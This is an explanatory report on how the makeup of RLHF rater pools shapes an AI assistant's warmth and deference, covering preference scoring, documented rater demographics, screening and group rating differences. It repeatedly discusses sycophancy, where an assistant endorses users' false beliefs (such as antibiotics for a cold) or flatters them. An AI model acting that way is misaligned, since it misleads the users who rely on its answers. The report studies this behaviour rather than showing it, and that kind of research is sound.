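# How the makeup of the rater pool shapes an AI assistant's personality and deference

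## How human ratings become an assistant's behaviour

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model, a program that takes some text and produces a likely continuation. Its developer trains it in stages. In the longest, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. After pretraining, it has learned a lot but does not behave like an assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages, prompts one such model with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model answers George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an act of Congress on internet gambling and the rights of plant breeders.

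Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. The developer shows the model example conversations and rewards it for correct answers where a computer can check them, as in mathematics. Much of what people want from an assistant can't be checked this way, so the developer asks people, called raters, to compare two or more answers to the same prompt and choose the best one. Training then makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they chose. The standard version of this method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). All the raters who contribute to one training dataset form its rater pool.

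Lambert says this stage mainly affects style, and gives the example of a user panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt answer tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer one acknowledges the stress, then recommends a single run-through and some rest. The advice is nearly the same, so a rater choosing between them is mostly choosing a style. Many thousands of these choices help determine how warm the finished assistant is and how readily it tells users they are wrong.

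### One prompt, from rater to assistant

Suppose a user writes that they have a bad cold and plan to get antibiotics to clear it up faster, adding that this is surely sensible. They are mistaken, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria. The developer draws two answers from the base model, meaning the model before this step of training. Answer A calls the plan sensible and wishes the user a quick recovery. Answer B explains that antibiotics will not help and suggests rest and fluids. A rater reads both and picks one. The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer form one item of preference data.

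OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, set the pattern that later developers followed. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors first wrote example answers for the system to imitate, then ranked answers it had produced. Raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, and each ranking yielded between six and 36 pairs, so a small team could produce many comparisons. The comparison data covered about 33,000 prompts.

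Raters can judge only a small fraction of what an assistant will write, so the developer trains a reward model to predict their choices. This is usually a language model modified to output a single number, which serves as a score for an answer to a given prompt. Training adjusts the model until the answers raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The preference data seldom record the reasons for those choices. If raters often pick answers that open with sympathy, sympathy raises the score, whether or not it was why they picked them. In *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject, Lambert lists what this one number has to reflect: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's psychology and culture and the layout of the rating screen.

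In the last step, the assistant answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the assistant close to the base model. Together, these reweight the answers the base model could already give in favour of those with higher scores. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a formula for this effect. If answers like A score well, the assistant will agree with users more often, on many subjects besides colds.

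Language models used as AI judges now do much of this rating in place of people. Lambert reports that academic researchers have found preference data from AI judges to be about as good as human data, but that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

### From choices to scores

The reward model needs a rule that connects choices with scores. The usual rule comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Bradley and Terry on paired comparisons:

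P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give a probability of one half. As rA increases relative to rB, the probability rises towards 1 without reaching it. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. A score of 3 can therefore only be interpreted by comparing it with another score.

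The formula also runs backwards, from choices to scores. Say that 100 raters see the antibiotics pair and 60 of them pick A, the answer that agrees. Setting the probability to 0.6 and solving gives

rA − rB = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41

An even split would give a gap of zero, and a 90/10 split would give a gap of about 2.2. Training finds these values by minimising a penalty. For each choice the raters made, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to that choice. If raters pick A in 60 of 100 comparisons, the average penalty is −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that a rater picks A. This is smallest when p is 0.6.

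In practice, few pairs of answers get a hundred raters. The reward model learns the 60/40 split from many different prompts where one answer agreed with the user and another corrected them. A mild preference for agreement in the rater pool then becomes a modest bonus for agreement in general.

The formula can also give a gap of 0.41 for quite different pools. Sixty raters may firmly favour A while forty firmly favour B, or all hundred may be nearly indifferent and lean slightly towards A. Lambert objects more broadly that a single score assumes stable and consistent preferences, whereas people's preferences drift as they work, shift with the framing of the question and are sometimes circular. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. The argument for using the formula anyway is that it often works well as an approximation.

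Some developers train the assistant directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, using a method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The method widens the gap between the assistant's probability of writing the chosen answer and its probability of writing the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy from before training. It makes its largest adjustments where the assistant still ranks a pair the wrong way round. It still uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but replaces the reward model's score with the change in the assistant's own probabilities. Direct preference optimisation is simpler and takes less computation, but it doesn't protect against a lopsided rater pool, because the assistant still learns from the raters' choices.

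### Disposition, deference and sycophancy

A disposition is a stable tendency in how an assistant behaves, such as warmth, bluntness or readiness to agree. The term comes from psychology, where it means the underlying tendencies that shape people's responses in social situations (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*). Applied to a language model, it describes a regularity in the output and implies nothing about feelings.

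Deference is giving way to the user's stated view, preference or self-assessment. This is often appropriate, as when someone asks for a wedding speech in rhyming couplets and the assistant writes one. Sycophancy is unwarranted deference. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, define it as inappropriate agreement, in which the assistant endorses what users claim, want or think of themselves when it should correct them, add a caveat or hold its ground. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, point out that the word's older sense, calculated insincerity for personal gain, assumes a human motive. The definitions used for language models are based on the answer, regardless of motive.

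Researchers disagree about how much the term "sycophancy" should cover. Shapira and colleagues count only the endorsement of a false belief that the user's message reveals, a narrow definition that makes the mathematics tractable. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) requires no factual error. It counts any answer that affirms the user in place of independent judgment or a correction that was due. Politeness, warmth and genuine agreement do not qualify on their own. Lavish praise for a weak poem is sycophantic only under this wider definition. The wider definition is more useful for questions about an assistant's personality, since much of what people complain about is flattery rather than false statements.

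Agreeing with a valid claim is not sycophancy on any of these definitions. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) illustrates this with subtraction. If a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5 and the assistant agrees, the agreement is sycophantic only if the model answers 6 when asked without a hint; otherwise it is an arithmetic error. If the user claims that 18 − 12 = 6, agreeing is correct. A count of how often an assistant agrees is therefore a poor measure of sycophancy unless someone has checked whether the claims were correct. Similarly, a rater who prefers "yes, that's correct" to a needless objection has rewarded accuracy, even though the preference data record a win for the more agreeable answer.

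### Agreeableness, and how to measure it in a model

In everyday speech, an agreeable person is pleasant and tends to go along with others. In psychology, agreeableness is one of the Big Five, the broad dimensions used to describe personality. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) uses four of its components: trust in others' intentions, altruism, cooperation (a preference for avoiding conflict) and sympathy. A very sympathetic assistant could still tell a user, kindly, that antibiotics will not shorten a cold, while a curt assistant could tell the same user to go ahead and take them.

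Agreeableness and the habit of agreeing tend to go together. Shah and colleagues had 13 small open models play 275 characters, scored each character's agreeableness with a 40-item questionnaire, and then gave the models opinions ending in phrases such as "Don't you agree?" In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable characters agreed more. The correlation reached 0.87 in one model but was −0.48 in the largest. The experiment is limited as evidence about sycophancy because its software searched the replies for words of agreement without checking whether the opinion merited agreement. The characters also came from written descriptions in the prompt, so the result applies more directly to role-play than to training by raters.

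Questionnaires of this sort are the easiest way to measure a disposition. The model rates statements about itself or a character, typically on a five-point scale, as a person would. It is doubtful that the answers predict behaviour. Contreras tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) by writing 300 items about behaviour specific to language models and giving each item 30 times to 25 models. The study also had 151 people rate a sample of the same models' replies to ordinary prompts. The average correlation between a model's self-description and its rated behaviour was 0.09. For guardedness, meaning caution and refusal, the correlation was −0.14, even though raters' scores were fairly reliable. One of the five scales is called "deference", but it measures staying within the task and withholding judgment, not deference as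 this report uses the term. Its correlation was −0.10, which is weaker evidence because the human ratings for it were unreliable.

Scenario tests examine the course of action a model recommends rather than how it describes itself. Taubenfeld and colleagues turned questionnaire statements into 2,262 dilemmas of the kind users bring to an assistant, each with two possible courses of action. The model gave advice in its own words, a second model sorted the advice into one course or the other, and ten people recorded which course they preferred. Models whose questionnaire answers endorsed thinking before acting often recommended the impulsive course. Even on dilemmas that split the ten people evenly, a single model's repeated answers favoured the same course more than 90% of the time on average.

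A third approach grades free replies directly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give each reply an agreeability score on a seven-step scale from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). The score measures agreement in the everyday sense, not the Big Five trait. A separate label records whether the user's claim was valid, and both are needed to identify inappropriate agreement. The language model that does the grading matched the majority of three human graders on 275 of 299 test items. That is good agreement, though the three graders had co-written the study and were using their own definition. Batzner and colleagues complained in 2025 that sycophancy researchers had not asked how people perceive the answers being studied. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) has since proposed a rating scale with items drawn from journal articles, blog posts and dictionary definitions. For tracing the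 influence of raters, graded replies and scenario tests deserve more weight than a model's reports about itself.

### Where a rater pool can leave its mark

Whether a rater picks A or B on the antibiotics prompt depends partly on who the rater is. A nurse will probably pick B, while someone who shares the user's belief may pick A and see nothing wrong with it. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fitted InstructGPT to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their raters and researchers, rather than to human values at large.

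The rater's role also matters, and it differs across three datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues compare. One asked crowdworkers to choose as if they had written the request themselves, another collected votes from real users of a public website, and the third recruited people in five countries to capture diverse values. Unlike a hired stranger, someone who holds a mistaken belief has a stake in hearing it confirmed. Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by InstructGPT co-author John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the answers, since separating the two jobs might avoid sycophancy.

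Pay also changes a rater's incentives. A contractor on a fixed fee per item loses money by stopping to look up what antibiotics do, while a volunteer can take as long as they like or skip the item. Lambert lists as open questions whether judgments made as paid work carry over to ordinary users and whether hours of repetitive rating change what a rater prefers.

Instructions can override a rater's own taste, though they may not always succeed. The InstructGPT team asked raters to prioritise helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. When a user asks for reassurance, a rater following the training instructions might favour a response that gives it, while one following the evaluation instructions might check whether the reassurance is justified.

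The developer then has to settle disagreements between raters, who in InstructGPT's case agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. This stage usually discards how strongly raters preferred an answer. Lambert notes that Anthropic's early raters used an eight-point scale, from much preferring one answer to much preferring the other, and that training reduced it to a win or loss. If the developer keeps all hundred votes on the antibiotics pair, the score gap is 0.41, but if a majority vote first turns them into a single label, the dataset records only a win for A and not the 40 votes for the correction.

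## Who the raters are and how they are chosen

Most developers hire their raters. Some projects let anyone rate answers on a public website, and a few recruit to quotas so that the pool resembles a population. The best-documented pools are described in research papers, and the commercial ones among them date from 2022 or earlier. Developers publish much less about the people who rate answers for today's assistants.

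### Hired workers

OpenAI found its 40 or so InstructGPT contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Ouyang and colleagues surveyed them anonymously and got 19 replies, so the percentages here come from a small sample. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% of respondents and Americans 17%, while seven other nationalities had about one person each. Roughly three-quarters of respondents were under 35, and nearly 90% had a university degree. Over 96% of the material the contractors worked on was in English.

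Anthropic used a different workforce for its early preference data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) says the company invited US workers with the "Masters" qualification on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid online tasks. About 20 of them produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers read these workers' conversations with the model and kept the people whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, guessing that people who write well also judge well. These workers and a similar number from Upwork formed a core of about 30 "select" workers, who got the high-priority tasks. The core was less White than the wider group (68% against 82%) and younger. None of the 28 select workers surveyed was 55 or older, compared with 18 of the 115 others.

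### Volunteers and voters

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) relied on more than 13,500 unpaid volunteers, who wrote, labelled and ranked messages in 35 languages. Information about them comes from the 270 people, about 2% of the total, who answered a survey on the project's chat server. Of these, 89.1% were male, and the median age was 26. The survey probably over-represents the most active volunteers, but so does the dataset, because a small number of power users contributed a large share of it. Spanish was one of the two dominant languages because well-known figures in Spanish-speaking machine learning had promoted the project.

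Chatbot Arena is a free public website where visitors type a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote. Its main purpose is to rank models, but its operators also release votes as preference data. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three each. English accounted for 77% of the conversations. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site had collected over 3 million votes by April 2025.

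Arena's public voting log identifies voters only by a scrambled code derived from a network address, so it doesn't show their age or occupation. Researchers can still use the code to follow a voter over time, although several people may share an address. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) did this in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, using votes on models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. The same voters became harsher, with the share of "both are bad" verdicts rising by 1.9 percentage points a month. Choices between the two answers were steadier, with the stronger model's share of decisive votes showing no trend across all voters in 2024. A pool's standards can therefore drift even if its membership stays the same. This is a bigger problem for scores and thumbs-up ratings than for the pairwise choices that reward models usually learn from.

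### Recruiting for variety

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, studied who holds which preferences. They recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a site that supplies research participants. For the UK and the US, they sought samples of at least 300 people that matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere they ran 33 separate country studies with quotas, so that countries with many Prolific workers would not dominate the sample. Every rating is linked to a profile of the rater, which includes a short statement of their values in their own words. The participants were born in 75 countries, but the researchers acknowledge that the sample still skews White, Western and educated, and everyone in it spoke English.

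Meta's Community Alignment dataset, first released in 2025, is larger and mostly not in English. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Only a subset of 2,215 people is balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers avoid calling this subset representative because they did not match it on education or region. They also commissioned a nationally representative survey of 15,000 people in the same countries, but those people did not supply the dataset's comparisons.

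| Pool | Raters | Recruitment | Published demographic facts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | About 40 contractors | Upwork and Scale AI, then a screening test | 19 replies: 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American; 74% under 35 | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, 2022 | About 30 select workers and a larger general group | Mechanical Turk (US only) and Upwork, then a review of workers' writing | 143 replies: 68% of select and 82% of general workers White; also gender, age, education, sexual orientation and disability | *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* |
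| OpenAssistant, 2023 | Over 13,500 volunteers | Open website | 270 replies: 89% male, median age 26 | Köpf and colleagues |
| Chatbot Arena, to January 2024 | About 90,000 voters | Open website | Language of conversations (77% English); no personal details in the voting log | Chiang and colleagues |
| PRISM, 2024 | 1,500 paid participants | Prolific, with country quotas | A profile for every rater; births in 75 countries | Kirk and colleagues |
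| Community Alignment, 2025 | 3,603 paid raters | A data-labelling platform | Five countries; a subset of 2,215 balanced on age, gender and ethnicity | Zhang and colleagues |

The number of raters can overstate how many people shaped a dataset. For Anthropic's data, Chiang and colleagues list 143 people and Zhang and colleagues list 115. These figures match the number of survey replies with and without the select workers, respectively. But about 20 people had produced most of the data when Anthropic made its selection. PRISM spread the work far more evenly, with a median of 19 comparisons per person.

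### How a screening test narrows a pool

OpenAI screened the contractors who applied. Its researchers ranked a set of answers by quality and flagged sensitive passages, meaning text likely to stir strong negative feelings, such as toxic, violent, judgemental or political content. Applicants did the same two tasks, and the researchers looked for people who agreed with them about 75% of the time on each. Applicants also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers marked out of seven, with six as the rough pass mark. Finally, applicants named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. Ouyang and colleagues explain that they could not legally hire by demographic group and used this last question to assemble a team that collectively covered many groups.

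Screening applicants by how often they agree with the researchers can produce a pool that is demographically mixed but uniform in judgment. Suppose that 200 people apply, 100 from each of two countries. Sixty from the first country and 40 from the second usually prefer blunt answers to gentle ones, and the other 100 usually prefer gentle answers. The researchers, who prefer blunt answers, test the applicants on 20 pairs of answers. Twelve pairs have an obviously better answer that everybody picks, and the other eight differ only in tone. An applicant who prefers blunt answers agrees with the researchers on seven of the eight tone pairs, scores 19 out of 20, and passes. An applicant who prefers gentle answers agrees on only one tone pair, scores 13, and fails. The developer can then hire 20 people from each country and truthfully report a pool balanced by country, although all 40 usually prefer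 blunt answers.

The reward model learns a different tone preference from the 40 hired raters than it would have learned from all 200 applicants. Among the applicants, blunt answers would have won half the tone comparisons, a score gap of zero under the Bradley–Terry formula. Among the hired raters, they win seven in eight, a gap of ln 7, or about 1.95. Combining the ratings differently would not restore the preference for gentle answers, because the people who held it never rated anything.

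How much a screen narrows the pool depends on the test. If tone decided only four of the 20 pairs, an applicant could disagree with the researchers on all four and still pass with 80%. The developer has a good reason to screen, because checking agreement with a careful researcher is an easy way to catch people who click at random. But a low score can result from either carelessness or different taste.

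OpenAI's own figures give little sign that screening narrowed the rater pool much. The company also hired a second group from the same vendors without screening them. These raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened raters. If screening had narrowed the pool, the screened raters should have agreed more. The two groups also had similar preferences when comparing InstructGPT with its predecessor, GPT-3. This is weak evidence about tone, though, because agreement also depends on how close the candidate answers are, and people with quite different tastes can agree that one model is much better than another. The vendors' workers may also have been fairly alike before any screening.

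Anthropic chose its workers without testing for agreement, and they agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time, which the company called poor. Some of the disagreement was probably due to worker error, since the workers often preferred answers with broken web links. Skipping the test preserves more of the variety in people's tastes but also more of their mistakes.

### What developers disclose now

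AI developers used to publish a few facts about their raters fairly often. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI gave survey results for 21 raters, who were more likely to be White and American. DeepMind's *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) reported that the raters for its Sparrow chatbot all lived in the UK and spoke English as a first language, and that 81% were White. In *LaMDA* (2022), a paper about an early conversational model, Google acknowledged that its crowdworkers might not fully reflect the model's users, partly because people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented.

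Newer documents contain less detail about raters. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the papers, technical reports and system cards published for six model families up to August 2025. OpenAI had published nothing about how it recruits or selects raters since InstructGPT. Anthropic's Claude 3 documentation attributes the work to "several data work platforms" that engage and manage the workers, and the Claude 4 documentation has a similar statement. Google wrote that it considers gender, age and ethnic diversity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives" behind Gemini, but did not make clear whether these include preference data. Chalkidis found that developers usually explain what raters had to do, but say little about how they chose and trained the raters or how raters' backgrounds might affect the data.

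Part of the reason is commercial. Lambert describes developers buying preference data from vendors in weekly batches, gives about $500,000 as an example of a smaller contract, and notes that the default terms often forbid publishing the data. He writes that, as of 2026, no open model (one whose trained weights anyone can download) comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. OpenAssistant is an exception, since its team released its rankings, contributor guidelines and models trained on the data in 2023, but Lambert's claim fits what Chalkidis found about current models. The largest recent human datasets released for models are in NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. PRISM and Community Alignment are well documented, but they are research datasets, so readers can't assume that the rater pools behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini have the same demographics.

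Developers also appear to be relying more on paid specialists. Lambert reports that professional workforces now generate the datasets for the most popular models, and that buyers must book mathematics and coding work weeks ahead. Slides for a short course by AAPOR (2026), the American association of public opinion researchers, list doctors, lawyers and linguists among the people who label training data, and describe them as expensive, scarce and suited to specialised tasks. Neither source gives the specialists' share of the ratings, so the size of the shift is unclear. Hiring by profession also selects who does the rating. A doctor is more likely than most people to know that antibiotics won't help a cold, but medical training doesn't settle how warmly an assistant should say so.

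*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) argues that using AI judges moves important decisions away from the people who contribute data and towards the judging model and whoever writes its prompt. A demographic survey of raters would miss those prompt writers. It would also be hard to know how much weight to give the survey because, according to Lambert, the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

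## What changes when different groups do the rating

The demographics of a rater pool affect an assistant only if different groups rate the same answers differently and models trained on those groups' ratings then behave differently. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested both conditions in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, then trained separate models on the ratings of women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black raters.

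### How much groups differ in their ratings

Each person rated five answers for toxicity, stereotypical bias, helpfulness, emotional awareness and sensitivity. Emotional awareness meant correctly identifying and considering the user's emotions, and sensitivity meant being thoughtful, encouraging and open. These two come closest to what people usually mean by a warm assistant. Raters used a five-point scale, from strongly disagreeing to strongly agreeing that the answer had each quality.

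Ali and colleagues estimated the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant, and reported the results as odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 50% chance means odds of 1. The odds ratio for men's toxicity ratings was 0.82. If a woman had a 50% chance of agreeing that an answer was toxic, a similar man's odds would be 0.82, which is a chance of about 45%. They describe this as men rating answers 18% less toxic, which makes a gap of five percentage points sound larger than it is. The table lists every statistically significant difference, converted the same way.

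| Dimension | Groups compared | Odds ratio | Chance of agreeing, if it is 50% in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Men, compared with women | 0.82 | 45% |
| Stereotypical bias | Men, compared with women | 0.79 | 44% |
| Emotional awareness | Conservatives, compared with liberals | 1.27 | 56% |
| Emotional awareness | Black raters, compared with White raters | 1.44 | 59% |
| Sensitivity | Conservatives, compared with liberals | 1.28 | 56% |
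| Sensitivity | Black raters, compared with White raters | 1.58 | 61% |
| Helpfulness | Ages 51–60, compared with ages 18–30 | 0.59 | 37% |

(The paper's summary gives the conservatives' figure for emotional awareness as 27.9%. Its regression tables show that 27.9% belongs to sensitivity and that the figure for emotional awareness is 27.1%.)

Most comparisons showed no significant difference. Germans and Americans didn't differ significantly on any dimension, and neither gender nor politics significantly affected ratings of helpfulness. The researchers estimated 14 group effects on each of five dimensions, 70 in all. Even if groups never differed, the usual 5% threshold would produce three or four significant results by chance. They found seven, so chance probably doesn't explain all of them. Only three would survive a strict correction for 70 tests: the gender gap on stereotypical bias,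 the gap between Black and White raters on sensitivity, and the age gap on helpfulness.

The prompts and answers were also unusual. Every prompt concerned gender, and many came from collections written to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers generated the answers with a small open model that had no safety filter, sometimes telling it to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. A conservative who rated a Republican-sounding answer as emotionally aware may have done so because they agreed with it. The analysis accounted for some instructions producing higher-rated answers overall, but not for groups reacting differently to the same instruction. The gap between liberals and conservatives might be smaller for answers about a cold or a job interview.

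In Google's DICES dataset, which covers safety more broadly, more than 100 American raters each judged the same 350 conversations between people and a chatbot, so differences between groups can't come from reading different material. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, compared DICES with four other sets of subjective ratings and found that its raters disagreed a great deal but that demographics explained little of the disagreement. Race was the best demographic predictor, but a weak one. Xu and colleagues suggest that judgments of harm are too complex for demographics to predict well. In the other datasets, age strongly predicted how people rated toxic comments and doctors' conversations with patients, while race was the best predictor of how they rated the politeness of emails.

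The evidence most relevant to an assistant's disposition comes from Taubenfeld and colleagues, who gave dilemmas to 550 people, mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom. Raters chose an empathetic course over a detached one 42% of the time, whether they came from England, the United States or elsewhere. Men and women differed by no more than two percentage points on any of the four traits studied: empathy, assertiveness, emotion regulation and impulsiveness. The youngest raters chose empathy 47% of the time, compared with 41–42% for older raters.

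These averages could hide disagreements that cancel out. Suppose younger raters recommend empathy towards a rude colleague but not towards an unreliable friend, while older raters recommend the reverse. Both groups choose empathy half the time but disagree about both cases. Reward models trained separately on the two groups would learn different advice. The figures from Taubenfeld and colleagues are good evidence that no large group in their pool consistently favours empathy, but weaker evidence that the groups want the same advice in each situation.

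### Why demographics predict individual ratings poorly

If groups rate differently, knowing a rater's group should help predict the rater's choices. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, using 111,780 ratings that 5,002 Americans gave to online comments. Their starting model learned each person's habits from that person's own ratings. They then added components shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. None of these additions significantly improved the predictions.

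As a control, the researchers shuffled people into random groups of the same sizes and trained the model again. The random groups worked about as well as the real demographic groups. The "ecological fallacy" in the title is the mistake of applying a group's average to its individual members. For example, White raters may on average be more likely to call African-American English toxic, without this being true of every White rater. The experiment shows only that demographics added little once the model had seen about 22 ratings from each person. They might still help predict the ratings of someone whose ratings the model hasn't seen.

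*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a language model predicts individual people's ratings of texts, including ratings by people who were not in its training data. The study used five datasets, including DICES, and trained Llama 3 8B, an open model, with a design that developers also use for reward models. Some versions received only the text, some also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, and some received an identification number for the rater. For raters seen in training, demographics improved predictions a little and the identification number improved them much more. Combining the two was no better than using the number alone. For new raters, adding demographics barely improved on using the text alone.

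The researchers found that the small gain for known raters came mostly from people whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the data. There was almost no gain for raters with common profiles. The model was using the unique profiles to recognise individuals and had learned little about how, say, older women rate politeness.

Other researchers have had more success with demographics. Xu and colleagues built a model with specialised parts that could each learn the rating habits of different groups. On a large set of toxic comments, it outperformed every model they compared it with, across all demographic groups. Orlikowski and colleagues had found no benefit from demographics in a 2023 experiment that used a sample from the same collection. Model design may account for the different results, since the earlier model handled one characteristic at a time and couldn't learn,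 for instance, that age matters differently for men and women. But the new model also differed from its comparison models in several ways, so its better results can't all be credited to demographics. On DICES, where the demographic signal was weak, it did worse than a version of Llama.

Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, looked for the conditions behind these mixed results. They divided a hate-speech dataset into training and test portions in 1,400 different ways, always testing on new comments and new raters. Demographic information helped most when raters had largely agreed on the training comments but disagreed on the test comments. It also helped more when there was more training data and when the same demographic combinations appeared in both portions. Even in a favourable example, it raised the chance that a classifier would score a randomly chosen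 hateful item above a randomly chosen harmless one only from 64.7% to 66.0%. Shuffled demographics slightly lowered that chance, so the gain depended on real information about the raters.

Demographics are most useful on borderline items, which matters for an assistant's personality. Most raters will reject a plainly wrong answer whatever their background, but a group's taste can affect ratings more when two answers differ only in tone. Cai and Zafarani studied hate speech and didn't test this, but their results make it risky to assume that weak demographic effects on safety ratings mean weak effects on warmth ratings.

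Groups can also differ in their ratings even when knowing a rater's group doesn't help predict that person's answers. In Ali and colleagues' toxicity ratings, women call an answer toxic 50% of the time and men 45%. If the pool has equal numbers of each, always guessing "not toxic" is right 52.5% of the time. Knowing the rater's gender doesn't improve that accuracy, because "not toxic" is still the best guess for men and either guess is equally good for women. Yet a reward model trained only on women's ratings would predict higher toxicity on average than one trained only on men's. Because reward models are trained on many people's choices, a difference too small to help predict any one person's rating can still affect the model's scores.

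Individual differences matter more when a pool is small. Suppose raters vary in how often they prefer the gentler of two answers, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The average for 20 randomly hired raters will typically differ from the population's average by about 4.5 points, compared with about 0.6 points for 1,000 raters. The gap between men and women on toxicity was five points, so in a pool of 20, chance in hiring can matter as much as the choice of group. For a pool as small as the one behind most of Anthropic's early data, a demographic table would be a poor guide to the raters' preferences, and testing those preferences directly would be much more useful.

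Developers could also try to represent a missing group by telling an AI judge to answer as a member of it. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested every combination of the available demographic characteristics on five open models and compared the results with human ratings. On toxicity, four of the five models agreed better with people when the prompt included one to three characteristics, but a full demographic profile was never best. On politeness, four of the five did best with no demographic information. Adding the rater's race reduced Llama's agreement with human raters from 0.35 to 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Recruiting people from the missing group is much safer than asking a model to imitate them.

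### Models trained on different groups' ratings

To see whether group differences reach the finished model, Ali and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to train seven small open models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. They trained a separate copy of each model on each group's ratings, using equal numbers of ratings for the two groups in each comparison. They used toxicity ratings to compare women and men, and ratings of emotional awareness for the comparisons by politics and ethnicity. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then scored the copies' answers.

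Averaged over the seven models, emotional-awareness scores were 0.049 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on White raters' ratings than on Black raters'. The scorer marked each answer as either emotionally aware or not, so a gap of 0.049 means about five more answers in every 100 counted as aware. Toxicity scores, which could take any value from 0 to 1, were 0.035 lower after training on women's ratings than on men's.

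Compared with the total effect of training, who did the rating had a modest effect on toxicity but a considerable effect on emotional awareness. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings reduced the toxicity score by 0.242 compared with a model that had no such training, and the gap between the women's and men's models was about a seventh of that. For emotional awareness, training on the full set of ratings raised the score by only 0.083, and the gaps by politics and ethnicity were each more than half as large.

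The statistics make these gaps look more certain than they are. The results were consistent across the seven models, but all seven learned from the same sets of raters. If the conservatives in the sample included a few people with unusual tastes, all seven copies trained on their ratings would pick up those tastes. Each person also rated only five answers from a pool of 1,761, so two groups' training data covered partly different answers. The 138 Black raters supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. The gaps could therefore partly reflect the particular people and answers in each set. A good control would be to train copies on two randomly formed groups and measure how much they differ, much as the 2023 experiment by Orlikowski and colleagues compared real groups with shuffled ones.

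Members of the same group also disagreed with one another. Ali and colleagues measured this for toxicity ratings with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. It ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters. An alpha of 0.33 means that raters disagreed about two-thirds as much as they would by chance. A model trained on conservatives' ratings has therefore learned an average over people who often disagree, and many conservatives might not like the result.

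#### Different standards or a weaker signal

Conservative and Black raters saw more emotional awareness in the original answers, but the models trained on their ratings showed less emotional awareness. Ali and colleagues attribute the models' behaviour to fundamental differences in how groups evaluate harm and emotional quality. Another possible explanation is that lenient raters give a weaker training signal.

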